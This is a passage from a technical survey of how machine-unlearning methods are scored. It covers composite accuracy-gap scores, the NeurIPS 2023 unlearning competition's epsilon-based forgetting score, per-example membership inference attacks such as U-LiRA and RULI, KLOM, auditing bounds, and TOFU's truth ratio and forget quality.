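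A reader therefore needs the original model's score next to the method's. One way to put them together is to calculate how much of the original shortfall a method has made up:

share closed = (ToW(θᵤ) − ToW(θₒ)) / (1 − ToW(θₒ))

The score is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for a model no better than the original. D has closed 65% of the shortfall. B and C score −2.2 and −2.1, so each has more than three times the shortfall it started with. The equivalent score for the average gap, 1 minus the ratio of the unlearned model's gap to the original model's, is 64% for D.

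The correction matters most when comparing forget sets of different difficulty. In Zhao and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results, fine-tuning scored 0.95 on the low-entanglement set, and SalUn scored 0.89 on the most memorised images. With no unlearning, the scores were already 0.94 on the first set but only 0.23 on the second. Fine-tuning therefore closed roughly a sixth of the gap to a perfect score of 1, while SalUn closed roughly six-sevenths.

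The share becomes erratic when the original model is already close to the target. On the least memorised images, doing nothing scores 0.99, so a method that scores 0.98 has a share of −1, even though the 0.01 difference could easily be noise. In such cases the two raw scores are more informative than the ratio.

Fan and colleagues' comparison of average gaps has no row for the original model, but their other figures limit how large its average gap could have been. If the original model classified every training image correctly, its forget gap for the random tenth of CIFAR-10 was 5.24 points and its retain gap was zero. The attack classified 12.88% of the forget images as unseen for the retrained model and should have classified fewer that way for the original, so the membership gap was at most 12.88 points. With a generous two points for the test accuracy gap, the average comes to about 5.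 Unlearning with random labels had an average gap of 7.15, so this score would rank it below the original model, which had unlearned nothing.

### Mean, product, harmonic mean and worst case

The rule in step 4 determines how far a good result can make up for a bad one. For the four models in the example, the table combines the same three closeness values (1 minus each gap) in four ways:

| Model | Mean | Product (ToW) | Harmonic mean | Worst case |
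|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (do nothing) | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| B | 0.85 | 0.55 | 0.79 | 0.55 |
| C | 0.83 | 0.57 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| D | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

D comes first and doing nothing second under every rule. Only the mean puts B above C.

A mean weights every measurement equally, so good results on some can hide a serious failure on another. Adding measurements that every model passes makes this worse. If the evaluator added a fourth accuracy that B matched exactly, B's average gap would fall from 0.15 to 0.11 without any change to the model.

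A product behaves much like a mean as long as the gaps are small. Writing the gaps as x, y and z:

(1 − x)(1 − y)(1 − z) = 1 − (x + y + z) + (xy + xz + yz) − xyz

For a model like D, the products of the gaps are tiny, so ToW is almost equal to 1 minus the sum of the gaps. For C, the products add about 8 points back to the score, which is why C moves ahead of B. When two models have the same total error, ToW is higher for the one whose error is spread evenly across the gaps than for the one whose error is all in one gap.

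A less obvious weakness of ToW is that once one factor is low, a drop in another reduces the score by less. If B lost ten points of retain accuracy, its ToW would fall by 5.5 points, while the same loss would lower a perfect score by ten. ToW also doesn't show which part failed, since a score of 0.57 could come from three gaps of 17 points or a single gap of 43. Because every extra factor can only lower the product, a score built from three measurements is not comparable with one built from four.

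The harmonic mean is the number of values divided by the sum of their reciprocals. A small value has a large reciprocal, so the lowest value has the most influence. If two closeness values are 1 and the third is 0.1, the arithmetic mean is 0.70 and the harmonic mean is 0.25. The harmonic mean therefore drops sharply for a near-total failure, but much less for a moderate one. B's harmonic mean is still 0.79 even though its forget accuracy is off by 45 points.

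Taking the worst value prevents any compensation between metrics, but it ignores all the other values. A model with a single gap of 17 points gets the same 0.83 as C, which has three, and repairing two of C's gaps would not raise its score. The worst value is also sensitive to noise, because the largest of several uncertain gaps is often the one that chance has inflated.

In a class-removal experiment by Jia and colleagues, the ranking of two methods depends on the rule used to combine the measurements. After Fisher forgetting, which adds scaled random noise to the weights, the CIFAR-10 model still correctly classified 20% of the images in the removed class, compared with 7% after gradient ascent and none for the retrained model. Yet Fisher forgetting has the smaller average gap, 5.3 points against 7.1, because it matched the retrained model within a point on the other three measurements,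 while gradient ascent lost seven or eight points of retain and test accuracy. The product and the harmonic mean of the four values give the same order. Only the worst case ranks gradient ascent first, and a company that had promised to remove the class would probably prefer that ranking.

### What absolute gaps lose

Step 2 drops the sign of each difference, so the composite score doesn't show whether accuracy was too high or too low. With a target of 0.86, forget accuracies of 0.99 and 0.73 both give a gap of 13 points, although the first model has forgotten too little and the second too much. The models need opposite corrections, but the average gap and ToW penalize both errors equally. Keeping the signs inside the average would be worse, since an excess of ten points on one set would cancel a shortfall of ten on another. Evaluators can avoid both problems by reporting the signed differences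 beside the composite score.

Because the gap has no sign, it also counts better performance as error. When Jia and colleagues removed a class from a heavily pruned network, their fine-tuned model had a test accuracy of 94.3% and the retrained pruned network had 91.8%, so the extra 2.5 points counted against fine-tuning. As the half-of-CIFAR-10 experiment showed, such a surplus can mean that the forget set still influences the model. Here the fine-tuned model had kept accuracy that the pruned reference lacked, but the gap alone is not enough to distinguish the two explanations.

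A gap can even shrink because the reference model's accuracy changed. When Jia and colleagues had models forget random images, test accuracy after gradient ascent was 89.28% in the ordinary network and 89.26% in the pruned one. The test gap still fell from 5.1 points to 4.1, because the pruned reference was about a point less accurate. Pruning did bring the other measurements closer to their targets, but the test gap's share of the improvement in the average gap came entirely from the reference.

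Differences on individual examples can also cancel out. Suppose the forget set has 100 images and the reference and unlearned models each get 86 right. The accuracy gap is zero, but the two models may have no errors in common, in which case they differ on 28 images. If the 14 images that only the unlearned model gets right are the ones it should have forgotten, it has failed to forget any of them. Zhao and colleagues therefore also counted the examples on which the two models' predictions differed. Scores that compare outputs example by example avoid this cancellation.

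Averaging over repeated runs can also hide errors. Fan and colleagues averaged each accuracy over ten trials before subtracting the reference value, so trials above and below the reference offset each other. When the task was to forget half of CIFAR-10, SalUn's average forget accuracy was 0.16 points from the reference, but the standard deviation across trials was 1.04 points. A typical trial therefore missed by several times the reported gap. The mean of the ten absolute gaps would have better described the error to expect from a single run.

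### Learned weights

The average gap and ToW treat their ingredients equally, and NoMUS leaves λ to the user. In the May 2026 version of their study, Khan and colleagues tried to learn the weights from data. They used 36 unlearned copies of LLaVA-1.5, the product of four methods, three sets of questions about images and three random seeds. Their Unified Quality Score is:

UQS = w₁(1 − a(θᵤ, S)) + w₂ a(θᵤ, R) + w₃(1 − M) + w₄ e^(−h/100) + w₅(1 − J)

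Here M is the score of a membership inference attack, h is the distance between the activations of the unlearned and retain-only models, and J measures how much their output probabilities differ. Activation distances have no upper limit, so the exponential scales them to between 0 and 1. A method's scaled distance does not depend on the other methods being tested. The usual alternative, rescaling between the best and worst methods in the comparison, changes every method's score whenever a new one is added.

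The weights depend on how well each measurement predicts closeness to the retain-only model. Khan and colleagues measured that closeness from the weights that fine-tuning had changed, about 9.6 million of them. They calculated a Spearman correlation between it and each measurement, replaced negative values with a small positive number, and divided by the total so that the five weights add up to 1:

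| Measurement | Correlation | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Retain accuracy | +0.484 | 0.656 |
| Membership inference | +0.224 | 0.304 |
| Forget accuracy | −0.418 | 0.014 |
| Activation distance | −0.215 | 0.014 |
| Difference in output probabilities | −0.051 | 0.014 |

Two measurements therefore account for 96% of the score, and the correlation for one of them, membership inference, was not statistically significant. Forget accuracy has so little weight that a model would lose only 0.014 for still answering every forget question correctly, so the membership attack is almost the only thing that keeps the original model from scoring high.

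The first three terms also omit the subtraction in step 2, so they contain no reference value. The term 1 − a(θᵤ, S) simply rewards lower forget accuracy. The tiny weight limits the harm, but the retain term then favours whichever model has changed least.

The signs are also puzzling. Khan and colleagues turned all five measurements so that higher means better, but they describe the quantity they correlated them with as a distance, for which higher means worse. Their interpretation makes sense only if they reversed the distance too. If they did not, they gave the largest weights to the measurements that rose with distance from the reference.

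On one of the three question sets, forget and retain accuracy were both close to 0 for all the models, and on another both were 1. Neither measure could separate the methods on those two sets, so differences between question sets may explain much of the correlation across the 36 models.

The resulting ranking is hard to defend. UQS ranked gradient ascent first and random labels second, although random labels did better on four of the five measurements, including retain accuracy. Gradient ascent led only on membership inference. It came last of the four methods on activation distance, and Khan and colleagues themselves say it collapsed the model. Adding up the ranks would have put random labels well ahead, but Khan and colleagues had rejected that approach because it gives an unreliable measurement the same weight as a reliable one.

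To test the ranking's stability, Khan and colleagues changed the weights at random 100 times and compared each new ranking with the original. Kendall's tau averaged 0.647, with a spread of 0.262. That average means about 18% of method pairs swapped order, and the spread means some sets of weights reordered the methods much more. Khan and colleagues call this stable, but with only four methods, one swapped pair can change which method ranks first.

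In the November version of their study, Khan and colleagues drop UQS and report the five measurements separately. They still use the distance D, a sum of two accuracy gaps, to check the other measurements, but they now describe its equal weighting as a choice and advise against using D as a general way to pick a method. They ask anyone who publishes a combined score to report its components, its weights and how changing the weights affects the ranking.

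## Scores that compare distributions of outputs

Accuracy gaps don't measure confidence, and they usually compare one unlearned model, or an average over a few, with one reference model. Several scores are closer to the formal definition of unlearning, which compares distributions of models. To calculate them, an evaluator makes many unlearned models and many reference models, then compares the two groups' outputs on one example at a time. The NeurIPS 2023 unlearning competition ranked its entries with the best known of these scores.

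### From many models to error rates

The competition's original model was a ResNet-18 that sorted photographs of faces into ten age groups. The forget set was about 2% of the training images, and no person appeared in both the forget set and the retain set. The organisers ran each entry 512 times and compared the results with 512 retrained models.

Take one forgotten photograph. Each model gives the correct age group some probability p, which the scorer converts to

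φ(p) = log(p / (1 − p))

This spreads out the values near 1, where the outputs of confident models cluster. A probability of 0.99 becomes 4.6 and one of 0.999 becomes 6.9. The photograph now has 512 numbers from unlearned models and 512 from retrained ones, and the next step is to test whether the two groups can be told apart.

The simplest test uses one threshold and assigns everything above it to one group. Another uses two thresholds and assigns everything between them to the more tightly bunched group, which helps when the groups have the same centre but different spreads. Triantafillou and colleagues found they needed both kinds because different methods produced output distributions with very different shapes.

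Each test can make two kinds of error. Let FPR be the share of unlearned models that it takes for retrained ones, and FNR the share of retrained models that it takes for unlearned ones. (ε, δ)-unlearning limits how small both can be. If M is the set of models that the test calls retrained, a retrained model falls in M with probability 1 − FNR and an unlearned model with probability FPR. The definition then requires 1 − FNR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ. Applying it to the models outside M gives 1 − FPR ≤ e^ε · FNR + δ. Solving both for ε gives the smallest value consistent with the test's errors:

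ε̂ = max{ log[(1 − δ − FPR) / FNR], log[(1 − δ − FNR) / FPR] }

The scorer tries many thresholds and keeps the largest ε̂, because a weak test's failure isn't evidence of good unlearning. If a test makes no errors, ε̂ is infinite. If only one of the two error rates is zero, the scorer discards the test, assuming that a larger sample would have contained an error of that type.

The allowance δ stops a handful of extreme models from determining the result. Suppose four of the 512 unlearned models and one of the 512 retrained models lie above some threshold. With δ at zero, this gives an ε̂ of log 4, or 1.39, although chance could easily produce it. With δ at 0.01, the allowance covers five models, so this threshold has no effect on ε̂.

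### From epsilon to points

The organisers' specification, *Evaluation for the NeurIPS Machine Unlearning Competition* (2023), sorts the ε̂ values into 13 bins, each 0.5 wide. The bins stop at 6.5 because 512 models per group cannot produce a larger finite value. An example whose ε̂ falls in bin n earns

H = 2 / 2ⁿ

points, so each step up in bin halves the reward. The forgetting quality F is the average over the forget set:

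F = (1 / |S|) · Σ H(εˢ), summed over every example s in S

The specification lists the points as 1, 0.5, 0.25 and so on, which requires numbering the bins from 1. The formula that Triantafillou and colleagues printed in 2024, n = floor(ε / 0.5), numbers them from 0 and so doubles every score, although the accompanying text numbers them from 1. The notes to the released code, by Triantafillou, Pedregosa and colleagues, in *Evaluation code for the NeurIPS 2023 Machine Unlearning competition*, refer users to the 2023 specification for details, so the intended rule is almost certainly n = floor(ε / 0.5) + 1. The choice doesn't affect rankings, but it matters when comparing published values of F.

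The table works through three examples, with δ close to zero and both error rates equal:

| Both error rates | Test accuracy of the attack | ε̂ | Bin | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 55% | 0.20 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.30 | 70% | 0.85 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 0.10 | 90% | 2.20 | 5 | 0.0625 |

If these were the only examples in the forget set, F would be 0.52. An example gets the full point as long as the best test is right less than about 62% of the time.

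The two error rates can differ, and ε̂ is most sensitive when one is tiny. A test that wrongly flags 1% of one group but misses half of the other is right 74.5% of the time. If both error rates were equal at that accuracy, ε̂ would be 1.07. Instead, ε̂ is log(0.5 / 0.01), or 3.9, and the example scores less than a hundredth of a point. This sensitivity suits privacy, because an attacker who can identify a few people with near certainty does real harm even if most others stay hidden.

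The averaging is less suitable for measuring privacy. A method that brings every example to an ε̂ of 1.7 scores 0.125. A method that forgets an eighth of the examples perfectly and fails completely on the rest gets almost the same F, although seven in eight of the people who asked for deletion are fully exposed. The organisers considered using the largest ε̂ in the forget set instead, but rejected it because many methods are about equally bad in the worst case, so it would barely have distinguished between them.

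### Adjusting for accuracy

The final score multiplies F by two ratios:

Final score = F · [a(θᵤ, R) / a(θᵣ, R)] · [a(θᵤ, T) / a(θᵣ, T)]

Each accuracy is an average over the sampled models. Running time is not part of the score, but an entry was invalid if it took more than eight hours to process 512 models, or about 56 seconds per model.

The organisers describe the ratios as penalties for falling below the retrained model, but the formula doesn't cap them at 1. After forgetting half of CIFAR-10, for example, fine-tuning had test accuracy two and a half points above the retrained model's. This would have raised its score by 2.7%, although the average gap and the tug-of-war score count it as an error. A gain on one set can also offset a loss on the other, so if a method loses 2% of its retain accuracy and gains 2% in test accuracy, its score barely changes.

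Forgetting affects this product much more than accuracy does. Moving every example up by one bin halves the score, whereas losing a tenth of test accuracy lowers it by only a tenth. The accuracy ratios therefore greatly reduce a collapsed model's score but have little effect on the ranking of two working models whose forgetting differs.

### The contest and its scores

The 1,121 teams submitted code without seeing the photographs, the models or the exact tests. Triantafillou, Pedregosa and colleagues report in *Machine Unlearning*, their slides about the contest, that 40% of the leaderboard beat the organisers' baseline of fine-tuning on the retain set.

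The scores were low in absolute terms. *NeurIPS 2023 Competition*, by Ahn, Lee and colleagues, describes their eighth-placed entry and reports a score of 0.094 for it, compared with 0.046 for fine-tuning and 0.0001 for gradient ascent. If every photograph had the same ε̂ and accuracy were unharmed, a score of 0.094 would correspond to an ε̂ of around 2, at which a balanced test is right almost nine times in ten. The winning methods were better than the alternatives but still clearly distinguishable from retraining.

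Their method resets some of the network's layers to random values, trains the network to reproduce the original model's outputs on the retain set, and repeats the cycle. It scored 0.062 when it chose the layers at random, but 0.049 when it chose them by estimated importance, slightly below plain fine-tuning in the same experiment. Ahn and colleagues explain that the importance estimate picks the same layers every time, so the 512 results vary too little to resemble 512 independently retrained models.

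Adding randomness can be a legitimate defence, because an attacker who sees one model cannot tell which part of its behaviour is noise. But the contest exaggerated the need for it. To save computation, the organisers started all 512 runs from one original model, whereas each retrained model started from scratch, so the runs could vary only through the randomness of the unlearning method itself.

### Checking the score with more models

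Triantafillou and colleagues later re-evaluated seven of the top eight entries with 1,024 models per group. They estimated F 20 times for each method and compared four ways of getting the models:

| Procedure | Original models trained | Retrained models trained |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh models for every estimate | 20,480 | 20,480 |
| Resampling from a fixed pool | 8,192 | 8,192 |
| The same models for every estimate | 1,024 | 1,024 |
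| One original model throughout, as in the contest | 1 | 1,024 |

The first three procedures gave similar values of F and ranked the methods in the same order, so a researcher can skip 95% of the training without much loss. The contest's own procedure, however, underestimated F for Fanchuan, the winning entry, which adds no explicit noise and is the most deterministic of the group.

Another risk is that the scorer chooses the thresholds on the same models it then uses to count errors, which makes the attack look more accurate than it is. When the researchers chose the thresholds on one set of models and counted errors on another, F rose somewhat for the unlearning methods, but their order stayed the same.

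Several contest entries beat SCRUB, SalUn, random labels, gradient difference and a method that pushes weights towards zero, both on F and on the final score. This comparison favours the entries, because their designers had spent weeks improving this score. The organisers tried to compensate by tuning the older methods on the final score too, but they searched only small grids of settings. The entries' advantage only partly carried over to a second dataset, of handwritten characters. Some entries kept their lead after light retuning, but the organisers found no good settings for Fanchuan in the range they searched.

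Sebastian Oleszko's entry had the highest forgetting score, F, but also the largest penalty from the accuracy ratios. It resets the 99% of weights with the smallest magnitudes and then fine-tunes on the retain set. SCRUB had high retain and test accuracy but a low F.

The accuracy gap was a poor proxy for F. Fine-tuning had the lowest F and left forget accuracy at 93.6%, compared with 85.6% for the retrained model. (Triantafillou and colleagues call this eight-point gap "the lowest" but treat it as a poor result. Since a smaller gap is better, they probably mean the largest.) But other methods had similar gaps to one another and very different values of F.

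They also compared F with the gap in the accuracy of a simple membership inference attack that uses only the loss. Even after 500 repetitions, the error ranges were too wide to support firm conclusions, but the methods appeared to rank differently, and Oleszko's entry no longer stood out.

The individual ε̂ values contain information that F leaves out. Some photographs had values close to the maximum for all twelve methods tested, and others were easy for all of them. For the rest, difficulty varied by method. Oleszko's entry and the one from Ahn and colleagues had the two highest values of F, but the photographs that were hardest for one were often not the hardest for the other, so one method may expose someone whose picture the other protects.

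### The cost of the score

Even the contest's low-compute procedure needs 512 retrained models to judge whether a method can replace one retraining. The 512 unlearning runs, at a fifth of a retraining each, could add the equivalent of about a hundred more. For a single deletion request, this defeats the purpose of unlearning. Triantafillou and colleagues reply that a developer could evaluate a method once and then use it for many requests, but only with good evidence that its performance holds up on new forget sets, and the mixed results on handwritten characters are not encouraging.

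Using fewer models means the score takes less compute but is much less informative. Kleiman and colleagues used the score as a further check on dropping the least influential examples before unlearning. They adapted the official code to CIFAR-10 because they could not get the face photographs, and ran it with 20 models per group. F was 0.019 with the full forget set and 0.021 with the smaller one, a difference within the margin of error.

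With 20 models per group, however, no test can give a finite ε̂ above log 19 (about 2.9), and even that value earns 0.03 points under the contest's rules. An average of 0.02 therefore suggests that the tests separated a good share of the images perfectly, which is much more likely to happen by chance with 20 models than with 512. With so many examples at the bottom of the scale, F cannot fall much further, so the result is weak evidence that dropping those examples did no harm.

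### Attacks tailored to each example

The competition score concerns which of two procedures produced a model, whereas a membership inference attack is used to infer whether one person's photograph was forgotten by a given unlearned model or was never in the training data. Most unlearning papers use an attack that applies one rule to all examples, which Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) call a population attack in *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations to Avoid a False Sense of Privacy*. The rule might treat any image with a loss below some value as forgotten, even though a picture of an ordinary cat has a low loss in every model and a picture of a strange one has a high loss in most.

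Their alternative, U-LiRA, builds a separate rule for each example:

1. Train many models on datasets that include the example, then unlearn it from each.
2. Train as many models on datasets without it.
3. Record φ(p), the converted confidence in the correct label, for every model.
4. Fit a bell curve to each group, with mean μᵤ and variance σᵤ² for the unlearned models, and μᵣ and σᵣ² for the others.
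5. Query the model under attack, and compare how well the two curves explain its output o.

If N(o; μ, σ²) is the height of a bell curve at o, the probability that the example was forgotten is

N(o; μᵤ, σᵤ²) / [N(o; μᵤ, σᵤ²) + N(o; μᵣ, σᵣ²)]

Perfect unlearning makes the two curves identical, and the answer is always one half.

Hayes and colleagues trained 256 networks on random halves of CIFAR-10. From each network, they unlearned 40 different sets of 200 images, all from a single class, which produced 10,240 unlearned models. They used half of these models to build the attack and the other half as targets, and each curve is based on 128 models.

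Before unlearning, the population attack and U-LiRA were about equally accurate, both above 78%. After SCRUB or the method that pushes weights towards zero, U-LiRA's accuracy was still above 70%, while the population attack's fell below 55%, which alone could suggest that unlearning had almost completely succeeded. If the errors were evenly split, these population attack and U-LiRA results would match the first and second rows of the points table above, with ε̂ values of 0.20 and 0.85 respectively. The attacks differed similarly on a language model, PaLM 2.

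Looking at examples individually also reveals harm that cancels out in an average. Several methods made some of the forgotten images harder to detect and others easier. Hayes and colleagues attribute this partly to each method forgetting different examples at different rates, so any single stopping point is too early for some and too late for others. They tried a simple way of choosing a stopping point for each example, but it did not help.

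The same two methods also affected the retained images, more than half of which leaked more information after unlearning than before. Neither retain accuracy nor the competition's F, which covers only the forget set, would show this.

The attack assumes an adversary who knows the training procedure, the unlearning method and the kind of data involved, which is more than most real attackers know. The networks also reached only about 73% test accuracy, because they trained on half of the data without the usual random alterations to the images. They probably memorise more than well-trained networks do, so the exact percentages may not hold for those. The difference between the two attacks is more informative, because both were tested on the same models, and the population attack even had the advantage of training directly on the outputs of the model it attacked.

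### Vulnerable examples and rare certainties

U-LiRA still draws its forget sets at random, and most random examples are easy to hide. Naderloui, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning*, argue that this understates the risk. Their framework, RULI, deliberately targets the examples most likely to leave a trace, and separates two questions that earlier attacks had merged:

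- **Privacy.** Given only the unlearned model, can an attacker tell a forgotten example from one that was never in the training data?
- **Efficacy.** Given an output for a forgotten example, can an evaluator tell whether it came from an unlearned or a retrained model?

If unlearning makes a model less confident about all unfamiliar images, its outputs for forgotten and unseen images may look alike, which protects privacy. But those outputs will still differ from a retrained model's, so the model fails on efficacy. Naderloui and colleagues found that most of the approximate methods they tested did not come close to retraining on efficacy.

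The privacy attack's score is the share of forgotten examples it identifies when it wrongly flags only 1% of the others. Against an unlearning method based on gradient ascent, the attack identified at least 20% on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and up to 54% when the model was GPT-2 and the targets were seven-word sequences from Wikipedia articles.

Average accuracy understates how serious this is. A true positive rate of 20% at a false positive rate of 1% gives a balanced accuracy of just under 60%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. But if those were the error rates for a single example, ε̂ would be log(0.20 / 0.01), or 3.0, and for the 54% figure it would be 4.0. The attack's positive results are usually correct. Because RULI targets vulnerable examples, these rates describe the risk to the most exposed people, not to an average user.

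### KLOM and differences across the whole range

An ε̂ depends on the one threshold, or pair of thresholds, that best separates the two groups. KLOM (KL divergence of margins) measures how far the groups differ over their whole range. A margin measures how strongly a model prefers the correct class to the others. According to the code repository *data unlearning bench*, the evaluator trains a set of original models and a set of fully retrained ones, unlearns the forget set from each original, and then compares the unlearned and retrained models' distributions of margins on each example. *Attribute-to-Delete* proposed KLOM and also introduced a new unlearning method.

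To calculate it, divide the possible margins into intervals. If rᵦ and uᵦ are the shares of retrained and unlearned models whose margins fall in interval b, the divergence in one direction is

Σ rᵦ · log(rᵦ / uᵦ), summed over the intervals

The score is zero when the distributions match. Unlike an accuracy gap, it detects when unlearned models are as accurate as retrained ones but much more confident, or when their confidence has the right average but varies too little.

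Suppose 20% of unlearned models and 1% of retrained models fall in one interval, and the rest fall in another. The best test gives an ε̂ of 3.0, as it did for RULI's 20%. The divergence is only 0.18, or 0.43 in the other direction, because it averages the large difference in the first interval with the small one in the second. KLOM is therefore suited to measuring how closely a method imitates retraining overall, and ε̂ to measuring what the luckiest attacker could learn.

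KLOM has a practical advantage over the competition score because evaluators can calculate it for retained and unseen examples as well as forgotten ones. This lets them measure damage to the rest of the model on the same scale as incomplete forgetting. The competition score measures the rest of the model only by its accuracy, so it would miss the kind of leak that Hayes and colleagues found in the retained images.

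### Auditing by lower bounds

Every ε̂ in this family comes from a particular attack, and a stronger attack might give a higher estimate, so the true ε can be much larger than ε̂. It can also be smaller, because the estimate comes from a limited number of models. To guard against this overestimate, an auditor can replace each observed error rate with the highest rate plausible given the sample.

Suppose a test makes one false positive in 512 trials and misses half of its targets. The observed rates give an ε̂ of 5.5. Using 95% upper limits on both rates lowers the estimate to about 3.9, and the auditor can then state with reasonable confidence that the true ε is at least that large. The NeurIPS Unlearning Competition specification describes such bounds but uses the raw estimates to save computation, reserving the bounds for the top entries. The choice matters less because of the competition's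 binning, which already gives an ε̂ of 3.9 almost no score.

*Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) uses membership inference to calculate lower bounds on ε for certified methods, which have a mathematical guarantee, and heuristic methods, which don't. The lower bounds were very small for certified methods and regularly in the tens or higher for heuristic ones. A large lower bound proves that a method doesn't achieve a small ε, but a small one shows only that this attack failed, so the assurance for certified methods comes from their mathematical proofs.

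The largest ε values need careful reading. An ε of 20 corresponds to odds of nearly 500 million to one, which cannot be established by counting errors with any practical number of models. Bounds of that size presumably rely on assumptions about the shape of the distributions. The audit also covers only δ = 0, where a very rare event can determine ε. If an output appears in 1% of unlearned models and in one retrained model in a billion, ε must be at least 16. With a δ of 0.01, this output would no longer place any limit on ε.

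Another kind of audit tests only whether the two sets of outputs differ at all, without using ε. *New framework for auditing machine unlearning* (Ribero, 2026) presents a Google Research method that tests for statistically significant evidence that two sets of observations come from different distributions. Such a test can catch differences that no single threshold would reveal. But significance depends on the number of samples as well as the size of the difference, so with enough models almost any approximate unlearning method would fail, including one whose outputs differ too little to help an attacker.

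## Composite scores for language models

Unlike an image classifier's label, a language model's correct answer can be worded in many ways, so evaluators often replace accuracy with ROUGE-L recall, the share of the reference answer's words that appear in the model's answer in the same order. *Towards Evaluation for Real-World LLM Unlearning* (Miao, Hu et al., 2025) gives an example of how this fails. The reference answer is "The author of the Harry Potter series is J.K. Rowling." One model answers "J.K. Rowling is their author", which is correct but matches only two of the ten words in order. Another model copies the reference wording but names the author as "Jhon", and its wrong answer matches eight.

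An evaluator can instead measure the probability the model assigns to the reference answer. Long answers are less probable than short ones because they contain more tokens (words or parts of words), so the usual measure is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, P(a | q)^(1/|a|), where q is the question, a the answer and |a| its length in tokens. But fine-tuning raises the probability of the exact wording of the training answers, so this measure may fall because the model has lost that wording, even if it still retains the fact.

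### The truth ratio

Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, tried to separate facts from wording by comparing a true answer with false ones, all phrased differently from the training data. They had GPT-4 invent 200 authors and write 20 questions and answers about each. The three standard forget sets cover 2, 10 or 20 authors, which makes 40, 200 or 400 questions. For each question, GPT-4 also paraphrased the true answer and wrote five false ones on the same pattern. If ã is the paraphrase and w stands for a false answer, the truth ratio is:

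R = [average of P(w | q)^(1/|w|) over the false answers] / P(ã | q)^(1/|ã|)

One question is which genre the invented author Carmen Montenegro writes in. The true answer is historical fiction, and a false one is romance. A model that has learned the fact should have a ratio well below 1. A model that was not trained on text about her has little basis for favoring either answer, so its ratio should be higher.

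The correction for length makes the ratio hard to interpret on its own. Suppose the true and false sentences each have 12 tokens and differ in only one. The model gives that token a probability of 90% in the true sentence and 1% in the false one. The true sentence is 90 times as likely under the model, but the ratio is (1/90)^(1/12), or 0.69. With six tokens in each sentence, it would be 0.47. This effect matters little when comparing two models on the same questions, because the lengths are the same for both.

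Papers also differ in how they calculate the ratio. *Replay What Matters* (2026) uses a geometric mean over the false answers, which gives an unlikely answer more influence than an ordinary average would. If four false answers score 0.4 and the fifth scores 0.01, the ordinary average is 0.32 and the geometric mean is 0.19.

### Forget quality and sample size

TOFU's forget quality compares the unlearned model with a retain-only model. The evaluator calculates the truth ratio of every forget question under both models, which gives two lists of values. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic D is the largest difference, over all values of t, between the shares of the two lists that lie at or below t. It ranges from 0 to 1.

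Forget quality is the p-value of the corresponding test: the probability of a difference at least as large as D if both lists came from the same distribution. A high p-value counts as good forgetting. For two lists of n values, the critical-value formula that Maini and colleagues give implies approximately

p = 2 · exp(−n · D²)

with a maximum of 1. The number of questions therefore matters as much as the distance:

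| Forget set | Questions | p-value if D = 0.15 | D that gives p = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 authors | 40 | 0.81 | 0.30 |
| 10 authors | 200 | 0.022 | 0.14 |
| 20 authors | 400 | 0.00025 | 0.10 |

A model at the same distance from its reference passes easily with 40 questions and fails badly with 400. Within one forget set, a smaller D always gives a larger p-value, so forget quality still ranks methods by distance. But its values are not comparable across forget sets, and a high value does not prove a match. A p-value of 0.81 means only that 40 questions are too few to detect a difference of this size.

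The test also pools the questions, so the two lists can be identical even if the unlearned model remembers one author too well and has over-forgotten another, while the retain-only model has the opposite pattern. The NeurIPS competition avoided this by comparing many models on each example, but Maini and colleagues considered its 500 or more training runs too expensive for language models.

The smallest forget set is the most lenient, but none of their four methods reached a p-value of 0.05 on it. Some models reached that value on the larger sets, but they had become unusable. A collapsed model assigns about equally low probabilities to true and false answers, so its truth ratios can resemble those of a model that never learned the facts. One unlearned model began a sentence about an author's plans and then repeated the word "running".

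Forget quality can also miss an obvious failure in a working model. *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth* reports an experiment in which gradient ascent unlearned the 40-question set from Llama-3.1-8B. The logarithm of the p-value rose from −20.73 to −5.03, an apparent improvement. Yet when the experimenters asked about the occupations of one author's parents, the model recited the training answer word for word. With the original training answers in place of the paraphrases, the logarithm was −31.05. (The paper describes these as base-10 logarithms, but an exact test on two lists of 40 cannot give one below about −22.7. They may be natural logarithms, which would not change the direction of the result.)

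### Model utility

Collapse can raise forget quality, so TOFU also scores model utility. This second score combines nine numbers, from three metrics (probability, ROUGE and truth ratio) on each of three datasets: the retain set, questions about real authors and questions about general facts. The truth ratio R enters as max(0, 1 − R), so that higher is better for all nine.

The three measures detect different failures. ROUGE falls when the model's written answers get worse, even if the model still gives the correct answer a high probability. Probability and the truth ratio can reveal knowledge that no longer appears in the model's written answers, for instance because the model has learned to decline questions.

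Maini and colleagues take the harmonic mean of the nine numbers so that good results cannot hide a very bad one. The table shows what happens when eight of them are 0.9 and the ninth falls:

| Ninth number | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 0.45 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| 0.1 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.48 |
| 0.01 | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.08 |

In the last row, the reciprocals of the eight good numbers add up to 8.9 and the reciprocal of 0.01 is 100, so the single low number pulls the harmonic mean down to 9/108.9, or about 0.08.

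The same rule also lowers the scores of models that have not undergone unlearning. In the 12-token example, if a model preferred the truth by 90 to 1, its truth ratio would contribute only 1 − 0.69 = 0.31. This probably helps explain why *Cascade* (Yu, Duan and colleagues, 2026) reports a utility of only 0.67 for Llama-3.2-3B and 0.41 for Qwen3-4B before unlearning.

TOFU measures forgetting by closeness to a reference, but its model utility score has no reference value, so higher scores are always better. After unlearning with the UNDIAL method, the Llama model scored 0.71 on utility, higher than both the original and the retain-only model, which scored 0.65. Papers such as *Temper-Then-Tilt* (2026) still use both scores with the same definitions.

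### MUSE and leakage from over-forgetting

The benchmark of Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *MUSE*, uses real text: BBC news articles and the Harry Potter books. It has six criteria, three for the people whose data a model should forget and three for the company that runs the model:

1. Verbatim memorisation. The model reads the start of a forgotten passage, and ROUGE measures how closely its continuation follows the original.
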